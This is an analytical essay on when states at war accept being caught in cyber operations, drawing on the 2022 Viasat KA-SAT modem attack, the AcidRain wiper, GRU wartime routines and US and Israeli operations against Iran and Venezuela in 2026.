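Hackers face a worse version of this problem because a successful attack on a computer can look like a fault. To get credit for it, the attacker has to leave recognisable evidence or claim it publicly. A public claim may not be believed, since anyone can claim to have caused a power cut. Acknowledging the attack privately to the victim avoids that problem and, as Poznansky and Perkoski point out, allows the victim to give in without the public demanding retaliation. But it doesn't improve the attacker's standing with anyone else.

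### Soldiers, spies and speed

A military commander may be willing to lose access to a network that a spy would want to keep. A spy reading a ministry's email wants to go on reading it for years. A commander who needs a radar off when the aircraft arrive may not care whether the access still works an hour later.

This difference grows in the early hours of a war. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, concludes from that year's American and Israeli attack that cyber operations have only a small window for significant impact once a war begins. If he is right, a commander who waits for a stealthier method may miss it. RUSI's commentary on Venezuela also points out that bombing infrastructure gives a more certain result than hacking it, so if a cyber unit insists on more time to cover its tracks, the air force may bomb the target first.

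Soldiers still need secrecy because they depend on surprise. Giles (2023) notes in *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* that Ukraine hid its plans for the Kharkiv counteroffensive of September 2022 well enough to surprise both the Russian army and the world's press. Military control should make a state less concerned about being identified after an operation, but at least as concerned about being detected before it.

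The start of a war does not always change who has authority over hacking, because soldiers may already run the operations. War can still change their orders. The GRU was a military service long before 2022, and according to Grossman and colleagues, it set up a dedicated information operations force in 2014. US Cyber Command is a military organisation in peacetime too.

Some of the workshop's participants also suspected that the GRU might avoid certain targets because it could not guarantee a narrow effect. They thought it might want operations it could control and sustain, which is a military reason for caution rather than a concern about law or embarrassment.

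### Leaders who expect to lose

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is one reason to think that leaders who are losing take bigger risks. In one of their experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, even though its average loss was larger.

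The experimental result is solid, but applying it to heads of government is much less so. The subjects chose alone between hypothetical sums with stated odds, whereas leaders have advisers, guess at the odds, and can often invent a third option. It is also hard to say what counts as a loss. A president whose army has just seized a province may see it as a gain he could trade away, or already as part of his own country. The theory predicts caution in the first case and gambling in the second, but outsiders usually infer which view he held from what he did.

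Political scientists have a second argument, "gambling for resurrection", which doesn't depend on psychology. A leader who expects to lose office, or perhaps his life, after any defeat has little reason to fear a worse one, so he should take a risky course if it offers some chance of victory. The exposure penalty shrinks for the same reason. If he thinks he has a one-in-four chance of still being in power to face it, a penalty of 20 becomes an expected penalty of 5, which is the reduction the worked example assumed.

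Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink neutral ships without warning may have been such a gamble, or its leaders may have trusted a bad forecast and thought the risk was reasonable. They knew the decision would probably bring the United States into the First World War, which it did within three months. But the head of the naval staff had predicted that Britain would sue for peace within five months, before American troops could make much difference. Most historical examples have a similar alternative explanation.

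Otto thinks hackers can disrupt systems but cannot take and hold land, and most cyber operations would not save a losing army. Desperation should therefore make leaders more willing to be caught, but mainly in the rare operation that they believe, rightly or wrongly, could change the war's outcome.

### Fear of a wider war

All five arguments are about the war a state is already fighting. It may be more afraid of the one it isn't fighting yet.

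*Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) argues that powerful states hide their involvement in foreign wars mainly to keep those wars limited. Its most striking case is the air war over Korea. The Soviet Union sent 40,000–70,000 people to fly aircraft and operate anti-aircraft defences, and they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to the spring of 1953. American intelligence soon noticed, and in late 1951 and early 1952 it reported that a "de facto air war" existed between the Soviet Union and the United Nations forces. Yet the United States also kept the secret, until it declassified the documents about half a century later.

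Of the four kinds of "getting caught", the Soviet Union suffered detection and private attribution but escaped public exposure, with help from the United States. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019), a review of Carson's book, explains two dangers that Carson thinks both governments wanted to avoid. Public anger could have forced American leaders to hit back harder than they wanted, and each side might have assumed the worst about the other's aims. By fighting in secret, the Soviet Union showed that it cared enough to intervene but not enough to challenge the United States openly.

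The evidence for Carson's theory is fairly good. In a review collected in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler reports that the theory correctly explains both what happened and why in 12 of the book's 16 interventions. But he finds it odd that, in the theory, those calling for a wider war have so much influence when every major power thinks such a war would be a disaster. He suspects that great powers keep these wars secret because they can tolerate losing them.

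Dan Reiter adds in his review that the military task itself may determine whether a state hides its role. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, it wanted to drive American forces off the peninsula, and a force small enough to hide couldn't have done that. China therefore intervened on a huge scale and accepted the risk of American attacks on its own territory, though it still called its troops "volunteers". Both objections suggest that fear of a wider war makes states hide when the stakes are moderate, but may not be enough to do so when the stakes are very high.

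Carson says little about hacking, as Winter-Levy notes. His argument may apply to it easily in one respect, because the public can't see an intrusion and two governments could agree to ignore it. It may apply less easily in another, because the Soviet pilots were visible mainly to soldiers and intelligence officers, but security companies now watch computer networks around the world and neither government can promise that they will keep quiet. Winter-Levy mentions a similar change in ordinary spying, where the investigative group Bellingcat exposed the Russian agents who had poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal. British officials reportedly learned of several of Bellingcat's disclosures shortly before the public did.

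The arrangement can survive exposure, because governments can still decline to confirm public reports. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. The deaths became public, but Cormac and Aldrich say the lack of official acknowledgement helped to defuse the crisis. The same could happen after a company exposes a cyber operation, provided neither government feels obliged to admit responsibility or accuse the other.

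Front groups may be the closest equivalent in hacking to China's "volunteers". Iranian state hackers have posed as independent activists several times, and Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" has made it harder for Russia to work out who is responsible for an attack. Reiter asks why such transparent fictions should matter, and thinks the answer may lie in general human behavior, since people in families and offices also keep the peace by ignoring things everyone knows.

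War can reduce the penalty for being caught attacking the enemy while increasing the penalty for being caught attacking a bystander. Once two states are openly at war, a hack adds little to the risk of fighting between them. The same hack against a powerful neutral could bring a new enemy into the war, which is especially dangerous for a state whose army is already committed.

### What an attack costs in intelligence

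A state at war may not fear the enemy's reaction but still try to avoid detection so that it can keep collecting intelligence. War makes intelligence more valuable and sabotage more tempting, but using access to a network for sabotage often ends its use for intelligence.

The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of the American and Israeli campaign in 2026 shows how useful undetected access can be. According to RUSI's commentary on Iran, the CIA passed Israel a human source's information about where he would be, and the two governments changed the timing of the operation to take advantage of it. Israel also already had access to Iranian security and traffic cameras. Attackers disrupted mobile phone towers near the compound so that no warning could reach his guards.

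The cameras were useful only because Israel's access to them had gone unnoticed for years. If Israel had used that access earlier, say to switch the cameras off during a lesser confrontation, Iran would probably have found and closed it. In the same operation, the phone towers had to fail for a few minutes at one particular moment, and discovery hardly mattered after that.

A state may still want to protect its access to an opponent's networks after fighting starts. Several former American officials and cyber operators told Breaking Defense (2026) that they expected the cyber campaign against Iran to shift towards collecting intelligence, with some capabilities held back for specific moments. RUSI's commentary on Venezuela argues that a large cyberattack during the American raid there in January 2026 would have risked access that might be more valuable for monitoring the country afterwards.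 A lull in visible hacking during a war may therefore mean that a state is using its access to collect intelligence.

Sanctions fatigue, however severe, will not remove this reason for hiding. The reason weakens if the state has several ways into the same network or expects to capture the building that houses it soon.

### Operations that governments have claimed or hinted at

In August 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service, the HUR, published documents that it said came from Russian naval systems. They included technical diagrams, a crew list and operating procedures for the *Knyaz Pozharsky*, a new submarine that carries nuclear missiles. A service that only wanted to collect intelligence would have kept the files secret.

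Three of the arguments fit the case. Russia had already invaded Ukraine, it would have suspected Ukraine anyway, and embarrassing the Russian navy was probably a large part of the aim. Because all three fit, the case can't show which of them mattered.

The submarine leak shows the limits of Ukraine's openness. Otto thought it highly unlikely that the hackers had got into the submarine's own network, and guessed that the files came from a contractor, a shipbuilder or a system on shore. The HUR seems to have kept its method secret, since an outside expert had to guess. Publication still warned Russia that those files had leaked, so the HUR must have thought the publicity was worth more than further collection from the same source, or had already lost access. Giles warns that Ukraine has controlled information about the war more effectively than Russia has, so outsiders cannot tell how many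 other operations Ukraine has kept secret.

During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the group Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, and Nobitex, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. Many analysts link the group to Israel, but Israel has not claimed the attacks. The group's claims are therefore evidence that it wanted publicity, but only indirect evidence that a state did.

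If Israel was behind the group, it chose to keep a layer of cover while openly bombing Iran. That would be unexpected if cover stopped mattering once everybody knew who was responsible. The reason may be legal. Winter-Levy cites the scholar Alexandra Perina's point that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of what states accept as lawful. A government might be happy for Iranians to think it had hacked their bank without wanting to defend attacks on civilian banks as a principle. It might also want to keep a separate identity for the next operation, or the group may be independent.

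American officials have been somewhat more direct. On 3 January 2026 US forces seized Maduro in Caracas. According to DefenseScoop, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that as the helicopters approached the coast the United States had begun "layering different effects" from Cyber Command, Space Command and others. President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone off "due to a certain expertise we have". *Venezuela strike marks a turning point for cyber warfare* (Miller, 2026) calls this one of the first times an American president had so publicly alluded to cyber operations against another country.

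Neither man said that hackers had caused the blackout. Officials briefed on the raid did say so, according to *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026), and added that the attackers had been able to let the power come back on. RUSI is more doubtful, because the Venezuelan grid had been failing for years and the United States had other ways of disabling it, including bombs that scatter graphite to short-circuit power lines. Cyber Command itself said nothing. As with Carrington's hint about Afghanistan, the operation may have been smaller than the public believes.

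Caine gave a similar account of the war with Iran. On 2 March 2026, two days after it began, he described Cyber Command and Space Command as among the "first movers" and said that their operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensor networks. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) presented this as a sign of continued willingness to discuss cyber operations in public, while noting that he gave little detail. He didn't identify specific networks or explain how anyone had gained access to them.

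By then the attacker's identity was hardly secret. According to the Department of War's transcript, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had opened the same briefing by announcing that his department had launched the operation on the president's direct orders. Disclosing that Cyber Command had taken part gave Iran almost no information it could use, and it may have impressed other governments. The disclosure also came after the opening attack, when surprise no longer mattered.

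The sanctions argument can't explain this openness, because the United States was not under heavy sanctions. It resembles the attacker in Edwards and colleagues' game who isn't hurt by blame. Its statements are good evidence that an open military operation makes some acknowledgement low-risk, but they are weak evidence on whether war reduces the penalty for a state with real cause to fear one.

Quieter periods offer a limited comparison. American officials discussed Stuxnet only anonymously. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off an air strike and reportedly approved a cyberattack on Iranian intelligence instead. This was a quieter response, suited to avoiding a war. In December 2025, weeks before the raid on Caracas, a cyberattack took down the website of Venezuela's state oil company and reportedly interrupted its deliveries. The company blamed the United States,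 but no independent researchers have confirmed that claim. Officials talked openly about hacking Venezuela only after American troops had landed there.

War may not be the whole explanation. Cyber Command first publicly acknowledged an offensive operation in 2016, against the Islamic State group's propaganda network, and Britain made a similar admission about the same enemy in 2018. The United States and Britain were therefore already becoming less secretive before Trump's second term. RUSI also notes that Trump likes to project strength. His hint about Caracas might have come from changed circumstances, a long-term trend or his own character.

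The American and Israeli campaign against Iran also included operations that nobody claimed. Just after the first bombs fell, someone hacked a popular Iranian prayer-time app and sent its users the message "help has arrived". The timing makes the likely suspects obvious, but RUSI treats the hack as less attributable than the Persian-language Telegram channel that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, openly started in the campaign's opening hours.

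## The Viasat attack of 24 February 2022

Russia has never claimed its best-known cyberattack of the war in Ukraine. As the invasion began, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems belonging to customers of Viasat, an American satellite company. Western governments blamed Russia, which has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case file from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The case is useful because Viasat has described the attack in unusual detail.

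### From the first login to the last modem

The attackers targeted the ground network for KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat had bought the business in April 2021, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of its former partner Eutelsat, still ran the ground network. Viasat published its main account, *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), on 30 March, five weeks after the attack. Mark Colaluca, its chief information security officer, gave much more detail at two conferences in Las Vegas in August 2023.

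On 23 February somebody started trying to log in to the network's VPN (virtual private network), a protected connection that administrators used to reach the control servers remotely. Several attempts failed before one worked. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* puts the first attempts at 5 p.m. local time in Turin, where the management centre was. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, which covers the same talk, puts them at around 6 p.m. These may be the same time, since 5 p.m. in Turin is 6 p.m. in Kyiv.

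In 2022 Viasat said that the attackers had exploited a misconfigured VPN appliance, but the following year Colaluca said the company still did not know how they had first gained access to the VPN. It had ruled out a previously unknown software flaw and default passwords, he said, and had looked into whether an insider was involved.

The attackers moved from the VPN into the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems, where they could see how many were online. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, or 5:02 a.m. in Kyiv, modems inside Ukraine began sending floods of hostile traffic that made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Engineers forced the offending modems off the network, but others took their place. The number of modems online fell slowly until about 04:15 UTC, when much larger numbers began to drop out across Europe. Over some 45 minutes, tens of thousands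 disappeared and did not try to reconnect. A few failed later. Reversemode's *Viasat incident* (2022), by the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, mentions a user whose modem failed at around 08:00 UTC, and Santamarta could not explain why the attack took hours to spread.

The attackers' commands had overwritten key data in the modems' flash memory, where a device stores what it needs to start up. Viasat said that a factory reset would restore the modems but that replacing them was often quicker, and by the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones. The UK government's press release later blaming Russia, *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022), quotes Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired", which contradicts the company's own report. The discrepancy made little difference to many customers, since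 thousands of modems never worked again.

Colaluca put the total at 40,000 to 45,000 modems, out of the 110,000 to 120,000 that the satellite served. The EU's cybersecurity agency had earlier reported at least 27,000. Only several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine, while tens of thousands were in other countries, including Poland, Germany, France, Britain and the Czech Republic.

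The outage also left operators unable to remotely monitor or control about 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept turning. Almost a month later, about 2,000 were still disconnected, according to a Wired article that the security news site HITB reposted.

After wiping the modems, the attackers sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that a modem that lost its connection could not get it back. When Viasat found a way to block this, they tried to keep particular terminals offline. Colaluca said they seemed to have specific targets in mind, but he would not say where the terminals were. He wrote in *Defending KA-SAT* (2023), the summary of one of his talks, that these attacks went on "with intensity for many weeks".

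Santamarta speculated in Aerospace America that the attackers sent the hostile traffic at the start to distract Skylogic's engineers while they installed the wiper. The later disclosures suggest that the attackers mainly wanted to keep people offline, though the same traffic could have done both.

British and EU officials said that the attack came an hour before the invasion. Viasat's times don't fit this very well, since most of the modems failed after 6:15 a.m. in Kyiv. Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* places the hack between 5 and 9 a.m., around the time that the missiles and troops arrived. Pearson (2022), in the Reuters report *Britain, EU say Russia behind cyberattack against satellite internet modems in Ukraine*, says it happened just as Russian armour moved in. An outage an hour before the invasion would have given Ukraine a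 little warning, but by 6:15 Ukrainians already knew that something was wrong.

### AcidRain and the update server

On 15 March 2022 somebody in Italy uploaded a file called "ukrop" to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. Researchers at the American security company SentinelOne noticed it, and in *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) identified it as a wiper for modems and routers. They thought the name might stand for "Ukraine operation" or for a Ukrainian political association, or that it might be a Russian slur for Ukrainians.

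AcidRain deletes files, overwrites every kind of storage it can find and restarts the device. It finds storage by trying a long list of possible names rather than going straight to the right place in a particular modem's memory. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen inferred that its developers either did not know the modem's software well or wanted a tool they could reuse on other devices. The pattern AcidRain leaves matched the memory of a modem from the attack, and after they published, Viasat confirmed that AcidRain was the wiper used.

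AcidRain's possible link to Russia was its similarity to VPNFilter, router malware that became known in 2018. The American authorities tied VPNFilter first to the hacking group APT28 and later to Sandworm, and they consider both groups part of the GRU. One of VPNFilter's components also destroys devices, and an automated comparison rated it 55% similar to AcidRain. No other file in VirusTotal's collection matched. But most of the shared code seems to come from a standard library that many unrelated programs include.

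The better evidence was that AcidRain and VPNFilter erase flash memory with the same unusual set of commands and may have been built with the same compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. But AcidRain was much sloppier. The researchers had "medium confidence" that the two shared some of their development, and said they could not definitively tie AcidRain to VPNFilter or Sandworm. This would be a weak basis for accusing a government. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, had more evidence because it matched Viasat's data against hackers it was already tracking, according to Thinkst's *Lessons Learned from the KA-SAT Cyberattack*.

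Accounts of how the wiper reached the modems appear to conflict. In March 2022 Viasat said it had no evidence that the attackers had used or compromised its normal processes for distributing and updating software. SentinelOne's researchers doubted this and suggested a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through a supplier they trust. In TechTarget's *New 'AcidRain' malware may be connected to Viasat attack*, Viasat disagreed and said the attackers had run the wiper using a legitimate management command. According to The Record's account of the 2023 talk, the hackers reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send out the wiper.

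These statements can probably all be true, because an attacker could use the update server to send its own program without altering a genuine update or going through the usual release procedure. Viasat's denial also covered only the evidence found "to date" in an investigation that was still going on. The later account is therefore the better guide to which server the attackers used, although it is a reporter's paraphrase and CyberScoop's report mentions only a system for communicating with the modems. Neither account shows that the attackers tampered with a real update. Doing so might have left the wiper where somebody could find it for days, but they seem to have sent it within hours of getting in.

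### Whom each government named

American intelligence officials had privately blamed the GRU by late March, according to a Washington Post story summarised in Payload's *US Has Privately Attributed Hack of Viasat KA-SAT Ground Infrastructure to GRU*. The public accusations came on 10 May 2022. EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*, an entry in a European database of cyberattacks, mistakenly gives the year as 2023. The British and American statements are dated 10 May 2022, as is the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022), which says the EU published its declaration that day.

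The governments did not all name the same culprit:

- The United Kingdom said that "Russia" was almost certainly responsible for the attack on Viasat. In the same statement it blamed Russian military intelligence for defacing Ukrainian government websites in January and for an earlier wiper, WhisperGate.
- The United States also named only "Russia" for the satellite attack. Blinken (2022), in *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, used the phrase "Russian military cyber operators" when he turned to WhisperGate and other wipers.
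- The European Union named "the Russian Federation", in a text that appears in full in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022).
- Canada went further and named the Russian military, in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022).
- Estonia named the GRU, as The Record's *Western powers blame Russia for Ukraine satellite hack* reported.

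Britain and the United States presumably had a reason for being vaguer about this attack, since they accused Russia's military of others in the same statements. They may have been less sure which service was responsible, or may have wanted to protect a source. In July 2025 Britain included Viasat in its *Profile* of the GRU's cyber operations, which lists about 20 attacks under three GRU units but does not assign Viasat to any of them. EuRepoC thinks Sandworm was "likely" responsible. The case against the Russian state is strong, since many governments made it and the invasion gave Russia an obvious motive. The case against the GRU is good but rests mostly on unpublished intelligence, and the unit remains uncertain.

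### How much did the outage hurt Ukraine's army?

On the day of the accusations, MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that Ukraine's military had suffered an immediate and significant loss of communication, because it used Viasat to command its forces. Much of the early evidence for this was a single remark by Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official. He told journalists in March 2022 that the attack was "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", but declined to elaborate.

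Later that year he told Zero Day that people had misunderstood him. The army relied mainly on land lines, he said, and satellite links were a backup. Ukraine had lost the backup, but its leaders could still reach its forces and the forces could still coordinate. Zero Day's reporter checked her recording of the March press conference and found that he had not been talking specifically about the military.

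Some readers objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia had jammed their radios. Somebody who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it had too little Viasat equipment for the attack to have had a huge effect, and that the mobile phone network had stayed up. At least one Ukrainian commander described military communications as "completely paralyzed" at times, but he was talking about jamming, in a story that did not mention Viasat.

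Zhora had a reason to play down the damage in the middle of a war, so his correction does not settle the question. Still, his account is specific, and nobody has published evidence of units that lost contact because of the hack. EuRepoC also concludes that the effect on the military campaign was limited. Ukraine most likely lost one useful channel at a bad moment and largely managed with the others, though particular units may have suffered much more. This is hard to check because Viasat has said nothing about the terminals that the attackers singled out.

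Russia's tolerance for exposure should be judged by what it expected to gain from the attack, rather than by the modest result. Blinken said that Russia meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion. If Russian planners believed that they could leave Ukraine's commanders unable to give orders on the first morning, they would have thought the stakes very high, though they may have been wrong about what the attack could achieve.

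### What Russia accepted and what it gave up

The attack was certain to be detected almost immediately. Engineers saw hostile traffic at 03:02 UTC, and within 36 hours Viasat had found that the modems' memory had been overwritten. Attribution to Russia was nearly as predictable, since few other states had any reason to cut Ukrainian communications that morning. Public exposure was less certain but very likely, because the attack had victims in several countries whose governments could share evidence. That exposure came after 75 days, but Russia has still not acknowledged the attack.

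By carrying out the attack, Russia gave up a way into the network's management servers. The known timeline suggests that this was not a large loss. The successful login came only hours before the wiper, and Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' data. As far as is publicly known, Russia did not sacrifice a long-standing source of intelligence. It may also have lost earlier footholds, because Colaluca said the attackers had a deep understanding of some aspects of how the network worked, which they must have learned somewhere. Nobody has said publicly how long the preparation took.

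The attackers also lost future opportunities. Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure, and the NSA and other American agencies warned satellite companies to tighten their security. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the access had low stealth, because using it prompted repairs that made it much harder to use again. Its stealth was still slightly above zero, since the hackers kept disrupting the network by other means for several weeks. With the invasion starting that morning, they had little reason to save the access for later.

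The political consequences for Russia are harder to separate from those of the invasion. The EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, said that the bloc had never before formally blamed the Russian authorities for a cyberattack, according to Deccan Herald's *EU blames Russia for satellite hack ahead of Ukraine invasion*. But the EU's declaration promised only to consider further steps. Kristina Walter, the NSA official who spoke alongside Colaluca, said that sanctions announced the same week were a result of the attribution, then conceded that they were not explicitly tied to the hack. Britain had by then sanctioned the GRU and claimed to have frozen more than £940 billion of bank assets. It seems unlikely that the West would have treated Russia much more gently without the hack.

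Britain imposed a more specific penalty in July 2025, when it sanctioned three GRU units and 18 GRU officers and cited Viasat among the attacks Russia had used to support the war. But Viasat was one item on a long list that included the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal, and the sanctions came more than three years later. A commander deciding in February 2022 whether to launch the attack probably gave little thought to such a penalty.

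### Accepted exposure, misjudged spillover, or secrecy until the effect

One explanation is that Russia expected to be identified and disliked the prospect, but attacked anyway because the gain was worth it. The timing supports this. The apparent lack of any effort to frame somebody else is weaker evidence. According to Britain's profile of the GRU, Sandworm posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. If the GRU also attacked Viasat, it used no disguise that has been reported. But a false trail would have been close to useless with Russian tanks crossing the border, so its absence shows that Russia saw no point in hiding, not that it was willing to accept the consequences of being identified.

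Russia may instead have misjudged how far the damage would spread. It had no obvious reason to cut off wind turbines in Germany, and the American statement called the effects outside Ukraine "spillover". Even Viasat did not know until the attack that a large wind farm depended on its service, so Russian planners probably did not know either. The crude, general-purpose design of AcidRain also suggests that the attackers were not thinking very carefully about who owned each modem.

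But the misjudgement can't have been total. The attackers had spent hours inside servers that showed how many modems were online, and most of the modems they destroyed were outside Ukraine. Viasat described their commands as "targeted". In the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*, Denmark said outright that Russia had been aware of the destructive effects beyond Ukraine, but it published no evidence and did not say whether Russia had known this before the attack or learned of it afterwards. The most natural reading is that the attackers knew they would hit civilians elsewhere in Europe but did not know, or did not try to find out, exactly whom.

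It is also possible that the attackers hit the whole section of the network because they could not identify the Ukrainian military's modems in time. Colaluca's remark about specific targets counts against this, but it seems to concern the later attempts to keep terminals offline, when the attackers had had more time to choose. If they lacked time, Russia accepted a larger diplomatic risk to meet the date of the invasion. That is tolerance by the definition used here, even if nobody in Moscow wanted to cut off German households.

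Most of the facts fit the explanation that Russia needed secrecy until the modems failed and had little use for it afterwards. The attackers broke in the evening before, which left defenders only a few hours to react. Walter said that the NSA had expected attacks on defence contractors but had not foreseen one on a satellite internet provider. After the outage began, the attackers continued for weeks even though Viasat knew they were there, which suggests that they were no longer trying to stay hidden.

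An alert administrator might have noticed the series of failed logins and locked the VPN that evening, which would have prevented the attack altogether. Either the hackers had no quieter way in, or they were careless, or they expected the defenders to be slow. None of these explanations suggests that they didn't care about being caught before the attack.

On this account, Russia accepted a great deal of exposure, but at a point when exposure could no longer stop the attack and added little to the punishment Russia already faced. The damage inside NATO might have had more serious consequences because it risked a wider war, but Russia may have judged, correctly, that no government would go to war over disabled modems.

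It is unclear whether the invasion made Russia more willing to take that risk. NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, when there was no full-scale invasion to excuse or conceal it, and did far more damage to bystanders than AcidRain did. If Russia's military hackers were already that careless about third countries, the attack on Viasat may only show their usual behavior.

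## Russian cyber operations in and beyond Ukraine since the invasion

NotPetya was one of several signs before 2022 that Russia's military hackers would accept being noticed. In December 2015 they cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. *Fog of War* (2023), a report by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, lists both blackouts among Sandworm's main campaigns, along with attacks on Georgia in 2018 and 2019.

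Russia must have expected the victims to notice most of these attacks, but it made some effort to direct the blame elsewhere. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which criminals use to lock victims' files until they pay. The GRU also hid its hacking behind invented activists. Between 2014 and 2018, personas such as CyberCaliphate and Guccifer 2.0 helped it misdirect attribution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant Unveils Russian GRU's Cyber Playbook Against Ukraine*. CyberCaliphate posed as supporters of the Islamic State group, and Guccifer 2.0 as a lone Romanian.

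Before the 2022 invasion, the GRU therefore already accepted detection once the damage was done, though it sometimes tried to avoid attribution. Noisy operations after the invasion are evidence of a change only if they were noisier than earlier ones, or noisy in a different way.

### The wipers of 2022

*Russia's War in Ukraine* (Black, 2023) dates Russia's active preparation for its cyber offensive from March 2021. Some of this preparation was conspicuous. On 6 April 2021, weeks after Russia began massing troops on the border, a group that Google thinks probably belongs to the GRU started sending malicious emails to at least 1,966 people in Ukraine, most of them in the government and armed forces. Ukraine's computer emergency response team published a warning two days later. In January 2022 the same group targeted many of the same organisations again and used two wipers, including WhisperGate,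 against government bodies.

The January attacks, which came before the full-scale invasion, are the best example of Russian sabotage in an acute crisis. Mandiant thinks they may have been a preliminary strike. They gave Ukraine some warning, which a state saving all its attacks for the first day of a war would have avoided. But Russia held back most of its wipers until February or later, so the crisis led it to use only some of what it had.

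Mandiant saw more destructive attacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, peaking around the start of the invasion. It counted at least six different wipers. In the first waves, the hackers often used access they had gained months earlier, and often lost it when the victims repaired the damage. Google suggests that Russia may have thought the destruction was worth the loss, or may not have prepared well enough to keep some of its access while using up the rest. Only the first explanation would mean that Russia decided to accept exposure.

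The GRU's conduct later that year suggests that it still valued its access to compromised networks. Its attacks slowed and became less coordinated after the first wave, and Google describes August and September as a phase of "maintaining footholds". Disruptive attacks picked up again in October, when Russia began its missile campaign against Ukraine's power grid. If the GRU had no longer cared about losing access, it would have had little reason to pause, unless it had none left.

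### A routine built for speed

In July 2023 Mandiant's Dan Black and Gabby Roncone described a routine that several GRU teams had followed throughout the war:

1. They got in, or back in, through edge devices. These are the routers, firewalls and mail servers that connect a network to the internet, and intrusions there are hard to detect.
2. They explored the network and stole information with software that was already installed, so that they needed less malware of their own.
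3. They gained enough control to send a wiper to many computers at once.
4. They ran a simple wiper, or another tool that cost them little to lose, such as ransomware.
5. They boasted about the attack on Telegram, a messaging service, in the name of supposed activist groups, whether or not it had worked.

Black and Roncone concluded with moderate confidence that the GRU had designed the routine to work faster and on a larger scale "while minimizing the odds of detection". This counts against the idea that the GRU had become indifferent to exposure. It still entered where nobody was likely to be looking, and it hid the operation until the data was gone, and only then wanted people to know about it.

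One attack in October 2022 shows how closely the GRU planned the publicity. A persona called CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn claimed on Telegram to have disrupted a victim's network, but the hackers had made a series of mistakes, and their wiper, CaddyWiper, did not run until 35 minutes after the post. The persona had always claimed to be independent of the GRU, but that is hard to believe because it announced the attack before it happened.

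The personas changed more than the malware did. The earlier personas CyberCaliphate and Guccifer 2.0 pretended to be foreigners with no link to Russia, while CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn openly took Russia's side and denied only that it worked for the state. This much weaker cover may still have given distant governments an excuse not to act, but it would hardly have fooled anyone in Kyiv. The change fits the argument that a state at war stops disguising its operations because the enemy will blame it anyway.

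Edge devices such as routers may also explain why the GRU attacked so often. The GRU had to divide its attention between destruction and espionage, and these devices let it do both, according to two Mandiant researchers whose conference talk SC Media covered in *Wipe it or exfiltrate*. A hacker who controls a victim's router can sometimes return after the victim has cleaned up its computers. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a better chance of keeping access after using it lowers the stakes needed to justify using it. The GRU could therefore have launched many more attacks for small gains simply because each one was less likely to end its access.

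### Short of people or short of patience

The rival explanation is that the GRU used crude tools because it had run out of better ones. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment assessment, Bateman (2022) lists inadequate capacity among the main limits on Russia's hackers. He argues that hacking needs a very high tempo to influence a war of this size, and that Russia could apparently sustain it for a few weeks at most. Ukrainian officials have also described Russian hackers struggling to keep pace.

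Some of the later attacks look like the work of a tired service. Russia used CaddyWiper repeatedly during 2022. In the summer of 2023, Sandworm attacked Ukrainian food and farming companies with what Microsoft (2023) called "rudimentary destructive malware".

But the GRU could still carry out sophisticated operations when it wanted to. Computer Weekly's *Revealed* reported that in late 2022 Sandworm disrupted Ukraine's power infrastructure with techniques that Mandiant had not seen before. The shortage of hackers was also partly Russia's choice, because it had more than it committed to the war. Bateman points out that Moscow maintained or even increased its hacking of targets outside Ukraine and did not make full use of Russian cybercriminals.

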